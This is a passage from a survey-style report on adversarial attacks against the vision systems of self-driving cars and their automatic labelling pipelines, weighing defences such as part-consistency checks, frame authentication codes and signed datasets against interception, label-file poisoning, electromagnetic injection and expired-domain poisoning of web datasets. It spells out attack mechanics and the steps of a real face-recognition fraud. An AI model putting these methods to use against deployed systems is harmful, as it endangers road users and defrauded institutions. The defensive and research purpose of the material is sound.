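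All these percentages describe clean test images with known labels, but a car may receive an image that already contains a patch. Zhou and colleagues prove that the usual masking test can't certify such an image once the patch has fooled the model, because the mask that hides the patch restores the correct class and the predictions then disagree. Their method, MRCert, uses up to four masks at once to tell clean, patched and doubly patched images apart. On ImageNet, with a patch 16 pixels wide, it certified 35.1% of images in the patched case. Checking every combination of up to four masks out of 36 would take 66,711 runs of the model.

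Like the vote among separately trained models, these methods protect classifiers that give one answer per image, so applying them to a detector's boxes raises the same difficulty.

### Do the parts belong to the object?

A consistency check looks for contradictions that an attack creates, whatever the size of the attack. *VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) checks whether an object's parts are where the tracker reports the object to be. If an attack moves a pedestrian's box to the left, the head and legs stay where they were.

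A second network finds the parts, such as limbs or bumpers, and the program draws a box around each set. It then pairs each tracked object with one set of parts of the same class if their boxes have an intersection over union of at least 0.5. If any object or set of parts remains unpaired, the system raises an alarm. This catches objects that have moved, vanished or changed class. Another network predicts how the parts should move from frame to frame and raises an alarm if, for instance, a running person suddenly takes on an impossible posture.

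The whole check ran at 23 frames a second on a laptop. It detected 99.49% of digital attacks on pedestrians and 100% of those on vehicles. The digital attacks seem to have moved, deleted or relabelled the tracker's boxes directly and left the picture intact, which would explain why the rates were identical for all four kinds of attack. The physical tests are better evidence, and in those the check caught 95 of 101 successful attacks. Most of the failures involved distant vehicles in the dark.

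Muller and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 1.78% for driving, 2.98% for surveillance and 3.29% overall. The overall figure can't be right if it combines the other two, because it is higher than both. Weighted by sample size, their average is about 2.4%. The rate was 20.2% in sports footage, which contains blurred crowds and contorted bodies.

They also tested attackers who knew about the defence and tried to move the parts along with the box. According to the abstract, this took perturbations 30 times stronger than in earlier tracking attacks, but the main text gives the increase as 49.9%. The 49.9% looks like a share of the full brightness range rather than an increase over earlier attacks, because the average pixel changed by 127.27 levels out of a maximum of 255. The factor of 30 would follow if earlier attacks changed pixels by about four levels on average.

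These adaptive attacks always succeeded when the attacker had unlimited control over the pixels. In 40 simulated videos, where the attacker could alter only realistic surfaces but with unlimited strength, about 85% succeeded. On real streets, the check caught every adaptive attack because the projector was too weak to hide all the parts. Muller and colleagues estimate that a strong enough projector would cost about $13,000 for attacks at night and $375,000 for attacks by day. A screen or a printed pattern may be cheaper, though people would easily notice changes of this size.

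The check can't detect invented objects, since a convincing picture of a pedestrian also has a head and legs. It would offer little protection against false signs like DiffSign's.

Checks across frames have a similar gap. PercepGuard compares an object's movement with its class, so a "person" who moves like a car sets off an alarm. In the comparison by Muller and colleagues, it caught 99% of attacks that turned a stop sign into a pedestrian, with 5% false positives. It caught none of the attacks on trackers, because a car whose box drifts sideways looks like a car changing lanes.

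### When both sensors confirm the same false object

A second sensor makes an attack harder only if the attack causes the two sensors to disagree. Gupta and Passerone describe the frustum attack, which keeps the camera and LiDAR data consistent. A camera measures direction well but not distance. A box in its image therefore corresponds to a pyramid-shaped region of space, called a frustum, that widens with distance. False LiDAR points anywhere inside this region match the same box.

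Suppose a real car 1.8 metres wide is 20 metres away. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, it is 90 pixels wide in the camera image. A cluster of false LiDAR points 0.9 metres wide at 10 metres covers the same 90 pixels. Both sensors detect a car in that direction, but the LiDAR places it at half the true distance. The attacker doesn't have to alter the camera image.

The attack was tested on three LiDAR-only designs and on five models that combine the sensors in three ways. The tests show that the sensors can give matching false readings, but Gupta and Passerone don't report success rates, so it's unclear how often an attacker would succeed. Checking distance, for example with radar or a second camera, might expose the attack.

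Other attacks use one object to fool two sensors. Gupta and Passerone cite 3D-printed objects designed to fool systems that combine cameras and LiDAR, and a patch that hides people from ordinary and infrared cameras at once. The SABER attack places objects in the scene that mislead a detector from several viewpoints and over successive frames, so it may also weaken checks that rely on consistency over time.

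### Why the attacker must know the defence

Testing a defence only with existing attacks can make it look stronger than it is, as happened with defensive distillation. In this method, a teacher network labels images with class probabilities, and a student network is trained on those labels. In 2016, Papernot and colleagues reported that it cut the success rate of an attack from about 95% to under 0.5%. A year later, Carlini and Wagner designed new attacks that succeeded 100% of the time against both distilled and ordinary networks.

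The defence had hidden the gradient without making the network robust. During training, the program divides the network's internal scores by a constant, for example 100, so the network learns to produce much larger scores. At inference, the program stops dividing them. If the score for "stop sign" used to exceed the score for "speed limit" by 5, the probability of "stop sign" was 99.3%. With a lead of 500, the computer rounds the probability to exactly 1 and the gradient to 0, so a simple gradient attack has no direction to follow. Carlini and Wagner recovered a usable gradient by working with the scores instead of the probabilities.

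*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites an analysis by Athalye and colleagues, which found that most proposed evasion defences relied on hiding gradients and were easy to bypass. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that AutoAttack's developers retested more than 50 defended models and found that the published robustness was often more than ten points too high. It adds that even TRADES, a well-known form of adversarial training, can hide gradients with certain settings.

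Eykholt and colleagues nevertheless argue that researchers judge defences too harshly, because they usually assume an attacker with unlimited access to the model and reject any defence that isn't almost perfect under that assumption. A real attacker has to get that access first, and many attacks need thousands of queries, which are conspicuous, so simple monitoring could stop such an attack before it begins.

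This objection is reasonable for a model behind a company's own interface. It is much weaker when a public teacher model does the automatic labelling, because an attacker can query that model a million times on their own hardware without leaving a trace on the developer's systems.

### What automatic labels change

Adversarial training assumes that the label is correct. If the teacher has labelled a stop sign "speed limit", the inner search looks for changes to the image that lower the model's confidence in "speed limit", and the easiest ones may well be those that make the stop sign's features clearer. The outer step then trains the model to keep predicting "speed limit" despite them, which in principle makes the wrong answer more stable.

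Experiments suggest that accidental labelling errors do less harm than this reasoning implies. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Interaction of Adversarial Training with Noisy Labels*, found that wrong labels harmed adversarial training with a strong smoothing effect less than they harmed ordinary training. They also found that an image was probably mislabelled if an attack could push it out of its labelled class in a single step, so developers can use such attacks to search for errors. This search might miss an error that an attacker repeats consistently, because the model could learn it as firmly as a correct label.

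Automatically labelled images can make a model more robust to evasion. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, used an ordinary classifier to label 500,000 extra images, then trained a robust model on these and CIFAR-10. It beat the best earlier results by more than five points, both in accuracy against strong attacks and in certified accuracy with randomised smoothing. A robust model needs many more examples than an ordinary one because it must give the same answer for all small variations of a picture, and extra pictures are useful even if their labels are only mostly correct.

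Extra data has remained common since then. Bunzel found that it was used by 26.5% of the robust CIFAR-10 models with the limit of 8 levels, 23.7% of the CIFAR-100 models and only one of the 30 ImageNet models. These shares don't separate pseudo-labelled images from other extra data, so they provide little evidence of how well pseudo-labels work today.

The method also gives attackers a chance to poison the unlabelled data, as Carlini did. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, 500 of 500,000 collected images would be poisoned, and adversarial training offers no obvious protection against a faint trigger on correctly labelled pictures. A developer who gathers unlabelled data to resist evasion therefore also needs the poisoning filters.

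Defending the teacher is easier in one respect, because labelling doesn't have to happen in real time. Running 666 masked copies of one million frames takes 666 million runs. At 100 runs a second, that is about 77 days on one processor, or less than a day on 100. A developer could run the masked copies only for doubtful frames, and have a person review those whose label changes. Even a certified label can be wrong, since a teacher that mislabels every bus stop as a truck can do so under any mask.

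A robust teacher also doesn't necessarily produce a robust student. The student receives a class and a box for each image, so it doesn't learn how to respond to a sticker that never appears in the training data. It would need adversarial or masked training of its own.

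## What can an attacker do on the link between camera and model?

The defences against evasion are designed for attackers who change the scene, or who change the image only within a stated limit. An attacker on the link between the camera and the model has neither restriction, and can replace the whole image or leave it alone and change the model's answer. Experiments support the main steps of such attacks, but most started with the attacker already on the link.

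Gupta and Passerone name eavesdropping, interception, replay and modification as the common mechanisms. An attacker can read the data, resend genuine earlier data, replace the data or alter part of it. The effect depends on where the attack happens.

| | Collection link | Input at inference | Model's output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading | reveals what the training set contains | supplies images for preparing an attack | reveals answers that help to train a substitute model |
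| Replaying | gives chosen images extra weight | shows an empty road after someone has stepped onto it | repeats an old list of objects |
| Replacing | adds images of the attacker's choice | shows a scene that doesn't exist | invents or removes objects |
| Altering | plants noise or a trigger | causes a wrong prediction | moves a box or changes a class |

An uncompressed colour frame of 1,920 × 1,080 pixels takes up about 6.2 megabytes, while a list of objects takes up a few kilobytes at most. A camera recording 30 uncompressed frames a second sends about 187 megabytes every second.

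### When the stream becomes training data

An attacker who alters frames on their way to the developer's storage is both intercepting and poisoning the data. If the attacker alters a frame before labelling, the automatic labeller processes the altered version. After labelling, the attacker can change the frame and its label separately, for example by putting a different frame under the label "stop sign".

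Cars can upload recordings long after the drive, so the attacker may have hours to compute the changes. Gupta and Passerone judge that many forms of interception need only low to medium capability, but that poisoning generally needs privileged access to a data or model pipeline. An exposed upload link could therefore make poisoning much easier than they generally rate it.

The attacker can also delete frames, which the survey counts as poisoning. Suppose a collection should contain 1,000 pictures of stop signs at night, and the attacker deletes 900 of them. The remaining pictures are genuine and correctly labelled, so a filter that looks for suspicious images would not detect the deletion.

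In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2025) tested an attacker who can change the label file. The data set has about 9,600 sound recordings, rather than images, of single vehicles at road junctions in Melbourne. Dahme relabelled 48 trucks as cars, and the trained model classified an average of 95.7% of the test trucks as cars over three runs. Overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

Trucks make up only 2.7% of the recordings, so failing on every truck would lower overall accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points. Likewise, if 1% of the objects in an image test set are stop signs, a model can miss every one and lose only one percentage point of accuracy.

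The 0.5% poisoning rate understates the attack, because the training set contained only about 182 trucks and Dahme relabelled a quarter of them. Accuracy didn't fall at all, although it should have fallen by about two points if the unpoisoned model had recognised most trucks. The model may already have been poor at recognising trucks, or other classes may have improved by chance. Dahme also reports relabelling 192 trucks at the highest poisoning rate, which is more than the training set contained.

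### A device that poses as the camera

At inference, the attacker has much less time. A camera recording 30 frames a second delivers one every 33 milliseconds. An attacker who needs 50 milliseconds for each frame must drop some frames, or process several at once and deliver them late.

On the small self-driving cars in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, the model has to finish within 33 milliseconds, and the motor has to respond within 100 milliseconds of the camera taking a picture. Computing a new adversarial example for each frame by projected gradient descent slowed the car's computer and lowered the frame rate. Simpler tampering with the images or the outputs kept the computer's speed and the frame rate close to normal.

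A universal perturbation avoids the delay because the attacker computes it in advance. In *A Man-in-the-Middle Attack against Object Detection Systems* (2022, revised 2023), Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström placed a small computer between a USB camera and an object detector. This device adds the same pattern to every picture and appears to the detector's computer as an ordinary camera, so the attacker doesn't have to break into that computer's operating system. Adding the pattern to a high-definition frame takes about 6.2 million additions, which is little work for a modern processor.

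To find the pattern, a program goes through a set of sample images, which could be a video clip of the target scene. It adjusts one shared pattern according to the gradient from each image. The detector proposes thousands of candidate boxes, and in simplified form the attacker's objective is

L = Σ cᵢ · pᵢ

where cᵢ is the probability that box i contains an object and pᵢ is the probability of its class. Raising L creates detections, and lowering it removes them.

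Suppose the detector has three candidate boxes and reports any whose score, c × p, exceeds 0.5. One box surrounds a real dog and scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The other two cover empty background and score 0.05 each, so L is 0.91. If the pattern raises both background boxes to 0.72, L rises to 2.25 and the detector reports two objects that don't exist. If the pattern instead lowers the dog's score to 0.10, L falls to 0.20 and the detector reports nothing.

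Wu and colleagues point out that the usual score for detectors, mean average precision, can't distinguish these two attacks. The score depends on how many real objects the detector finds and how many of its boxes are correct. A detector therefore scores zero whether it reports nothing or reports 200 boxes with none around a real object. In a car, the first failure could mean hitting a pedestrian and the second braking unnecessarily.

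The score also doesn't reflect how strong an attack is, because a false "dog" lowers it equally at 60% and 99% confidence. And it includes mistakes the detector makes without any attack. Wu and colleagues therefore measured the change in confidence, the number of boxes, and the share of boxes that stayed in the same place at each step of the search for a pattern.

These measures helped improve the search. Plain projected gradient descent kept moving the false boxes around, which the usual score didn't show because it stayed at zero throughout. Reducing the step size slightly each round helped. With a factor of 0.9, the step size after ten rounds is 35% of the original. The search took longer to settle than with a factor of 0.99, but it ended with more boxes and higher confidence.

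All these measurements come from running a YOLO detector on stored pictures from VOC2012. Wu and colleagues also describe and demonstrate the device itself, which makes it plausible that such a device can add a pattern to live video. They don't report its frame rate, its delay or how often the detector then fails.

The third measure doesn't fill this gap, because it compares rounds of the search, not successive video frames. A tracker may ignore a false object unless it appears in several frames in a row. A fixed pattern might well produce boxes in the same place in each frame, but this would need a test on video.

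The attacker doesn't need access to the device that runs the detector, but computing the pattern requires the detector's gradients. The attacker must therefore know the model or hope that a pattern made for a similar one also works. The paper states in its conclusion that the attack makes no assumption about access to the detector, which is true only of access to the device.

### A pattern that works from any frame

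Some systems classify short video clips instead of single pictures, for example to detect that someone has fallen. Li, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems*, attacked a classifier that processes 16 frames at a time. An attacker can add a repeating 16-frame pattern to the video, but doesn't know where the classifier's clips begin. If a clip begins at the fifth frame of the pattern, the classifier receives frames 5 to 16 and then 1 to 4.

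Li and colleagues therefore trained a pattern to work with all 16 starting points. They also wanted it to hide only one action, since errors on every action would look suspicious. An ordinary universal perturbation made the classifier miss "applying lipstick" 84.0% of the time but left it only 45.2% accurate on the other actions.

The table compares three selective patterns. The first number in each cell is the percentage of clips of the target action that the classifier got wrong, and the second is the percentage of other clips it still got right. Without an attack, the classifier was 96.1% accurate on the first data set, which shows everyday actions, and 90.0% accurate on the second, which shows hand gestures.

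| Target action | Trained for one starting point | Trained for all starting points | One picture repeated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applying lipstick | 68.3, 84.2 | 84.0, 87.5 | 87.6, 83.4 |
| Sliding a hand to the right | 52.4, 82.4 | 85.1, 81.0 | 84.6, 80.0 |
| Shaking hands | 57.8, unclear | 79.0, unclear | 70.9, 54.8 |

The last row is less reliable because the paper gives 57.78% in one place as the first pattern's success rate and in another as the classifier's accuracy on other gestures under the second pattern.

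A single repeated picture worked about as well as a moving pattern for the first two actions, so even a simple device might be enough. For shaking hands, it disrupted almost half of the other gestures, which an operator would probably notice. Li and colleagues knew the classifier and its training data, and they assumed the attacker could intercept the video but didn't build a device to do it.

### Altering each picture as it arrives

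A fixed pattern can't adapt to the picture. Wang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Man-in-the-Middle Attacks against Machine Learning Classifiers via Malicious Generative Models*, instead trained a generator that alters each image in one pass:

1. An encoder compresses the image into a short list of numbers, and a decoder rebuilds the image from them.
2. The attacker retrains the decoder so that the rebuilt image still resembles the original but makes the classifier give a wrong answer.
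3. During the attack, each image passes through the encoder and decoder once. The attacker doesn't have to query the classifier.

The retraining minimises

c · A + ‖g(x) − x‖

where g(x) is the rebuilt image, c balances the two terms, and A is the lead of the highest-scoring other class over the class the attacker wants. If the classifier gives "bird" a score of 7 and the attacker wants "truck", which scores 4, A is 3. Once "truck" draws level, A stays at 0, and from then on only the second term counts, which keeps the picture close to the original.

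The table shows how often the classifier gave the answer the attacker wanted, as a percentage averaged over ten target classes. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits.

| What the attacker knows | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier and encoder | 97.6 | 99.6 |
| Classifier only | 97.9 | 99.7 |
| Encoder only | 38.2 | 58.6 |
| Neither | 37.6 | 58.1 |

The success rate of over 95% in the abstract therefore depends on the attacker knowing the classifier. An attacker without that knowledge trains on a substitute classifier, and most attempts then fail on MNIST. The test images were also favourable, because Wang and colleagues kept only those that the classifier recognised both before and after a benign encoder and decoder had processed them. The rebuilt CIFAR-10 images were blurry.

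The generator took 0.2 milliseconds for a digit and 0.35 milliseconds for a CIFAR-10 picture. Wang and colleagues describe this as 10,000 times faster than attacks that optimise each image separately. The comparison probably exaggerates the advantage. They report about 1.9 seconds for one of the slower attacks, although it takes a single gradient step, which should need only milliseconds on such a small network. Software overhead may account for most of that time.

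It is also unclear whether the speed carries over to larger pictures. A 640 × 360 frame has 225 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image. If processing time grew in proportion, the generator would need 79 milliseconds, more than twice the time available. But graphics processors handle many pixels at once, and small networks are now fast. Yang and colleagues' medium-sized detector processes a frame in about 5 milliseconds on a small computer, so processing time alone is unlikely to stop an attacker in 2026.

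### Interference without opening the cable

An attacker may be able to alter the data a camera sends without cutting into the connection, because wires and electronics can pick up electromagnetic signals like an antenna. According to *A Simulation Framework for Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2024), such signals cause errors in the transmitted bits, which appear as coloured strips in the picture. The paper cites earlier work in which these attacks hid objects from object detection or created false ones, with success rates of 81% to 99.3%.

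*Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2025) produced a new kind of rainbow-coloured strip in pictures from a common type of sensor and reported that the strips made several detectors less accurate. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) tested object trackers against simulated interference in which the attacker chooses the position and width of a limited number of stripes. This gives the attacker far less control than a device that can set every pixel.

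*AD²* (2026) studied signal injection against complete driving systems in the CARLA simulator and found that altering only some frames made driving significantly worse. It proposes a detector for altered frames, but tested it only against attackers who didn't know about it. It argues that an attacker who did know would need very precise sound or electromagnetic patterns, which background noise makes hard to produce. That argument is reasonable for interference from a distance, but a device inside the link can add exact pixel values.

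*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) examines an attacker who alters either the camera's data or the radar's, but not both, before the system combines them. This restriction helps to isolate the effect of each sensor, but it excludes an attacker on a network that carries both streams, who could make the false data agree.

### Changing the answer instead of the picture

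An attacker who controls the model's output doesn't need an adversarial example. If the model correctly reports a stop sign 20 metres ahead with a confidence of 0.97, the attacker can delete that detection before it reaches the planner. Adversarial training, smoothing and masking can't help, because the model has made no mistake.

*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* tests attacks on small cars. In these cars, a network predicts a target point from images of the road, and a controller turns that point into a steering angle. Tampering with the prediction on its way to the controller changed the steering strongly in 13-second runs and took hardly any extra computing time.

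The controller limits the steering angle and prevents sudden movements, but a moderate, constant error can stay within those limits. If a shift of 0.1 in the target point turned the wheels by 3 degrees, a constant shift of 0.2 would turn them by 6 degrees, which is an ordinary angle on a bend.

The attacker in these tests already had access to the car's software and network, so the tests measured the damage after a break-in and not how hard it is to break in. The cars also drove at only 1 to 2 metres a second and had no special defences.

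A receiver could detect such tampering by comparing the command it gets with a protected copy of the model's output. It could also check the list of objects against the picture, as Muller and colleagues' body-part check does, as long as the picture reaches the checker by a route the attacker doesn't control.

In automatic labelling, changing the teacher's output poisons the student, as in the label-only attack of Jha and colleagues.

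### How can the receiver check the link?

Camera links often carry a checksum, a short number computed from the data that reveals accidental errors. It doesn't stop an attacker, who can change the picture and compute a new checksum. The receiver needs a check that depends on a secret:

1. The computer sends the camera a random number, and the camera returns an answer that only its secret key can produce. This establishes the device's identity. The two then agree on a temporary key that nobody else on the link can work out.
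2. The camera uses the temporary key to compute an authentication code for each frame and sends it along with the frame. The computer repeats the calculation and rejects the frame if the codes differ.
3. The camera includes a sequence number that increases with every frame. The computer rejects any number it has already passed.
4. The camera also includes the time. The computer rejects frames that are too old.

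The code for a picture x is

code = MAC(k, n ‖ t ‖ x)

where MAC is the function that computes the code, k is the temporary key, n is the sequence number, t is the time, and ‖ joins the pieces into one message. If the attacker changes a single pixel, or gives an old picture a new number, the code no longer fits. With a code of 128 bits, one guess has a chance of about 1 in 3.4 × 10³⁸ of being right.

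Checking only the camera's identity would not stop a device like the one Wu and colleagues built. The device could pass the random number to the real camera, return the camera's answer, and then start altering pictures. The codes prevent this because the device doesn't have the temporary key.

Sequence numbers and timestamps catch different attacks. If the computer has just accepted frame 5,001, it rejects a replay of frame 4,200. But an attacker who delays the whole stream by two seconds keeps the numbers in the right order. At 50 km/h, the car travels 28 metres in those two seconds. The computer can detect the delay from the timestamps, as long as its clock agrees with the camera's and the attacker can't change either clock.

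Encryption keeps an attacker from reading the pictures but doesn't always prevent changes. With some encryption methods, flipping a bit in the encrypted data flips the same bit in the decrypted picture, so the receiver still needs message authentication codes to detect tampering.

Interference through the air would also make the codes fail, but the receiver would then have no usable picture. The codes turn a deceptive attack into a loss of data, so the car must be able to drive or stop safely without that camera. *AD²* suggests switching to a backup controller, but leaves this to future work. *A Simulation Framework for Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* notes that shielding helps, although openings for lenses and cables weaken it. It also describes a proposal to detect damaged data packets by changing the transmission protocol, but nobody had reported a detection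 rate for this method.

The MIPI Alliance, the industry group behind the CSI-2 connection between image sensors and processors, has published security specifications that cover device authentication, data integrity and optional encryption. They protect only the cars that use them, and they cover the sensor's data but not the list of objects that the model later sends to the planner, so that link needs its own authentication codes.

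### Signing images and data sets

An authentication code suits two devices that share a key. But a training image passes through the car, the storage service, the labeller and the training program, and if they all shared one key, any of them could forge a code. A digital signature avoids this because the camera signs with a private key, and everyone else can check the signature with a public key that can't create signatures.

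The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group, publishes C2PA, a specification for attaching a signed record of origin and edits to a media file. The record is needed because resizing or compressing a picture changes its data, so the camera's signature no longer matches it. Each program that changes the picture must therefore sign the new version and refer to the old one. Dahme proposes the same principle for a whole training pipeline, in which every stage signs its output before the next stage uses it.

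Signed images can still end up with the wrong labels, so Dahme's design also protects the data set as a whole. It uses a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if the data changes at all. The program computes a hash for each example from its identifier, label and files, then combines the hashes in pairs until only one, the root, remains.

With four frames, the program combines h₁ and h₂ into one hash and h₃ and h₄ into another, then combines those two into the root. If an attacker changes the label of frame 3, h₃ changes, and so do the hash above it and the root. The training program recomputes the root before it loads any data and stops if it doesn't match the signed root. To check one frame in a set of one million, the program needs about 20 other hashes instead of the whole set.

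The developer can publish the root in a log that allows additions but no changes, so that nobody can replace it later without being noticed. Dahme also recommends a signature method designed to resist quantum computers, since a data set may stay in use for more than a decade.

Dahme reports that the program stopped when it received an altered label file, but did not test an attacker who had stolen a signing key. He calls such cryptographic records the only reliable defence against both of his attacks, but his overview says that checking accuracy class by class would also reveal the relabelled trucks. That check takes little effort and works even if the labels were wrong before anyone signed them.

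### A valid signature on a false picture

A valid signature shows that the holder of a certain key signed this data and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show that the scene was real or that the label is correct:

- If someone puts a sticker on a stop sign or holds a screen in front of the camera, the camera signs a faithful picture of the deception.
- If an attacker sends false laser pulses at a LiDAR sensor, the false points are in the data before the sensor signs it.
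- If the labeller mistakes a bus stop for a truck, it signs the label "truck".
- If the developer computes the root after poisoned images have arrived, the record protects the poison from later changes.

An attacker inside one of the devices can also alter data before the device signs or encrypts it. Wang and colleagues consider data sent to online image-labelling services difficult to change in transit, because the connection is encrypted and the routers are protected. They suggest that an attacker would instead plant the generator in the user's own software, which would then send altered pictures over a properly encrypted connection.

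An attacker can also delete frames. Signing each frame doesn't reveal that others are missing. Sequence numbers reveal gaps, but developers normally keep only some of the recorded frames, so gaps are expected even without an attack. To detect deletions, the car would need to sign a list of every frame it recorded, and the developer would need to record why each missing frame was dropped.

Signatures are useful even when they don't prevent poisoning. If the developer later discovers an attacker's sticker in one car's recordings, they can use the signatures to identify every other picture from that car and remove or review them.

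### Preparing an image before it is sent

Moon, An and Song (2022), in *Preemptive Image Robustification for Protecting Users against Man-in-the-Middle Adversarial Attacks*, took a different approach. They considered people who upload photographs to a website, where a model classifies them, and an attacker who adds noise on the way. The user has the picture before the attacker does, and can change it slightly so that later noise has less effect. The user's program solves

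minimise over x′ the maximum of L(x″, c(x))

where x is the original picture, c(x) is the classifier's prediction for it, x′ is the prepared version and x″ is the version after the attack. Both changes, from x to x′ and from x′ to x″, must stay within the same limit. The program repeatedly simulates attacks on the prepared picture and then adjusts the picture so that they do less harm.

The table shows the classifier's accuracy under AutoAttack, in per cent. The first column is for an adversarially trained classifier and unprepared pictures. The other two are for prepared pictures and a classifier trained to work with them.

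| Images and limit | Unprepared | Prepared, attacker unaware | Prepared, attacker aware |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 8 of 255 levels per pixel | 51.7 | 82.9 | 88.5 |
| CIFAR-10, total change of 0.5 | 71.2 | 89.3 | 80.8 |
| ImageNet, 4 of 255 levels per pixel | 27.5 | 48.2 | 61.0 |
| ImageNet, total change of 3.0 | 27.6 | 43.6 | 47.5 |

In the first row, most of the gain came from preparing the pictures, since the original classifier also reached 81.7% on prepared ones. The advantage would probably be smaller today because ordinary adversarial training has improved since then. The best model in Bunzel's 2026 comparison reached 75.3% with the same limit and no prepared pictures.

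In three of the four rows, the attacker who knew about the defence did worse than the one who didn't. This is because the aware attacker's picture counted as a success only if it stayed within the limit around the original picture, which the attacker had never seen. A real attacker wouldn't have to stay within that limit and could use whichever method worked better. The lower of the last two numbers in each row is therefore more realistic, and it is still at least nine points above the result for unprepared pictures.

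Preparing a picture before sending it can make a mistake harder to change, as adversarial training on wrong labels can, because it reinforces the classifier's own prediction. The sender must know the classifier, and simulating many attacks on each picture would probably take longer than the 33 milliseconds a camera has. A car that uploads its recordings after the drive would have enough time, but nobody seems to have tested what a student model learns from pictures prepared for its teacher. Preparation also resists only small changes, so it doesn't stop an attacker who replaces the picture or changes the label afterwards. A receiver that checks signatures can reject changes of any size, so preparation is most useful for people who upload to a service that doesn't check them.

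## Have such attacks happened, and what access do they need?

Criminals have deceived face recognition by replacing the camera's picture or wearing a disguise, but automatic labels played no known part in those crimes. Researchers have shown that an outsider could poison large image collections cheaply, though there seems to be no documented case of anyone poisoning a vision system in commercial use.

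The American non-profit MITRE maintains a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems called MITRE ATLAS. It separates incidents from exercises, which are mostly researchers' tests and demonstrations. Of its first 56 case studies, 16 are incidents, and five of those involve images or video. Two other incidents involve poisoned data, but the data were chat messages and malware files.

### A video in place of the camera

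The clearest criminal case of interception comes from Shanghai. According to MITRE ATLAS, starting in 2018 two people got past the face recognition of the city's tax office, set up a shell company and sent invoices to supposed clients, fraudulently collecting $77 million. A security team at the Chinese company Ant Group reported the attack. ATLAS cites a newspaper article but no court document, so the sum is somewhat uncertain.

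Prompt Risk DB's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System* summarises the steps in the ATLAS record. The attackers:

1. obtained identity details and sharp photographs of faces from an online black market
2. registered accounts in the tax system under those identities
3. bought cheap, customised phones and obtained a modified version of Android and a virtual camera app
4. used software to turn the photographs into videos with effects such as blinking eyes
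5. presented the videos to the face recognition service through the virtual camera.

The service may well have matched the faces correctly, since the videos showed the people whose identities the attackers had stolen, but it wrongly accepted a video as a live person. ATLAS mentions no adversarial noise or interference with training data or labels.

The attackers also owned the phones, whereas someone who wants to alter a car's camera feed first has to get access to the car. When the attacker owns the phone, authentication codes help only if the camera keeps its key in hardware that the owner can't control.

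More recent cases show that such tools exist, but give less evidence of their use in crimes. ATLAS records that in October 2024 researchers at Cato CTRL identified ProKYC, a tool on sale to criminals that creates false identity documents and selfie videos. ATLAS counts this as an incident, but its entry describes how a criminal could use the tool rather than a particular fraud. It also lists an exercise in which iProov, a company that sells face verification, got face-swapped video past identity checks on mobile phones, including tests of whether a live person is present.

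iProov's chief scientific officer told SecurityBrief US that there had been an "explosion" in ways to attack identity checks over the previous 12 months. His company sells protection against them, so an independent count of successful frauds would be better evidence.

### Wigs and altered logos

Another man defeated an identity check without any special software. Between October 2020 and December 2021, he filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California and received at least $3.4 million. He obtained fake driving licences that combined stolen personal details with photographs of himself in wigs, then wore the matching wig in each selfie that the verification company ID.me required. ID.me and the state's employment department noticed the fraud, and in 2023 a court sentenced him to six years and nine months in prison for this and another fraud.

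ATLAS classifies this as evasion of an AI model, but the face-matching step gave the right answer, because the same man was in both pictures. He should have been stopped because his licence was forged. A model trained to withstand adversarial examples would have made no difference.

A case from December 2022 is closer to evasion as researchers define it. Norton's research group found altered brand logos in the logs of a commercial system that detects phishing websites from their appearance. Someone had changed the logos by hand, and they evaded the model that detects imitated brands, though other parts of the system still flagged the sites. ATLAS bases its entry on the paper *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*. Nothing in the Shanghai or California cases suggests that those attackers used gradients either.

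### Tests on deployed products

Researchers have gone further than criminals in applying published attack methods to real products. In 2020, a MITRE team attacked a commercial face identification service through an ordinary customer account. The team queried the service to find out which people it could identify, trained a substitute model on public data, and used expectation over transformation to design a patch. Placing the printed patch in front of the camera caused the misidentification they wanted. ATLAS gives no success rate, so this shows only that the attack was possible at the time. Later tests on commercial traffic-sign systems had mixed results.

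In 2021, another team put backdoors into trained models by inserting a small extra network that detects a visual trigger and then overrides the app's answer. They built the network using a general image collection and a few photographs of the trigger. They found 54 vulnerable Android apps, including ones for recognising banknotes and faces. The attack needs no poisoned training data, but the victim has to install the altered app.

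Some studies examine the product that contains the model. Trend Micro's *Exploitable Flaws Found in Facial Recognition Devices* examined the security of four devices and described ways to misuse them. Wang, Luo and Lau (2023), in *The Living Dead*, studied 18 Android face recognition software kits, as well as attacks that need no deepfakes. All these projects are evidence that weaknesses exist, but not that criminals have exploited them.

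### What $60 buys

Poisoning a large public data set can be cheap. Many such data sets are lists of web addresses and captions for images, and each developer who uses the list has to download the pictures. If the owner of a listed domain stops paying for it, anyone can buy it and put a different picture at the old address. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, call this split-view poisoning, because the developer receives a different picture from the one the list's maintainer saw.

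"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" compared domain prices with the number of listed images on each domain. At July 2023 prices, $60 a year was enough to control at least 0.01% of LAION-400M (about 40,800 of its 408 million captioned images). For $1,000, an attacker could control at least 0.05% of LAION-400M and 0.10% of a similar list, COYO-700M. The COYO-700M share was already available on the day the list was released, because some domains had expired during the nearly year-long collection.

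To find out whether anyone still downloaded these lists, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each of ten data sets and logged the requests. They counted a download only if one internet address requested at least 90% of the images they controlled from that data set, including at least one from each of the six domains. They found over 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, but they poisoned none. Their server answered every image request with an error message.

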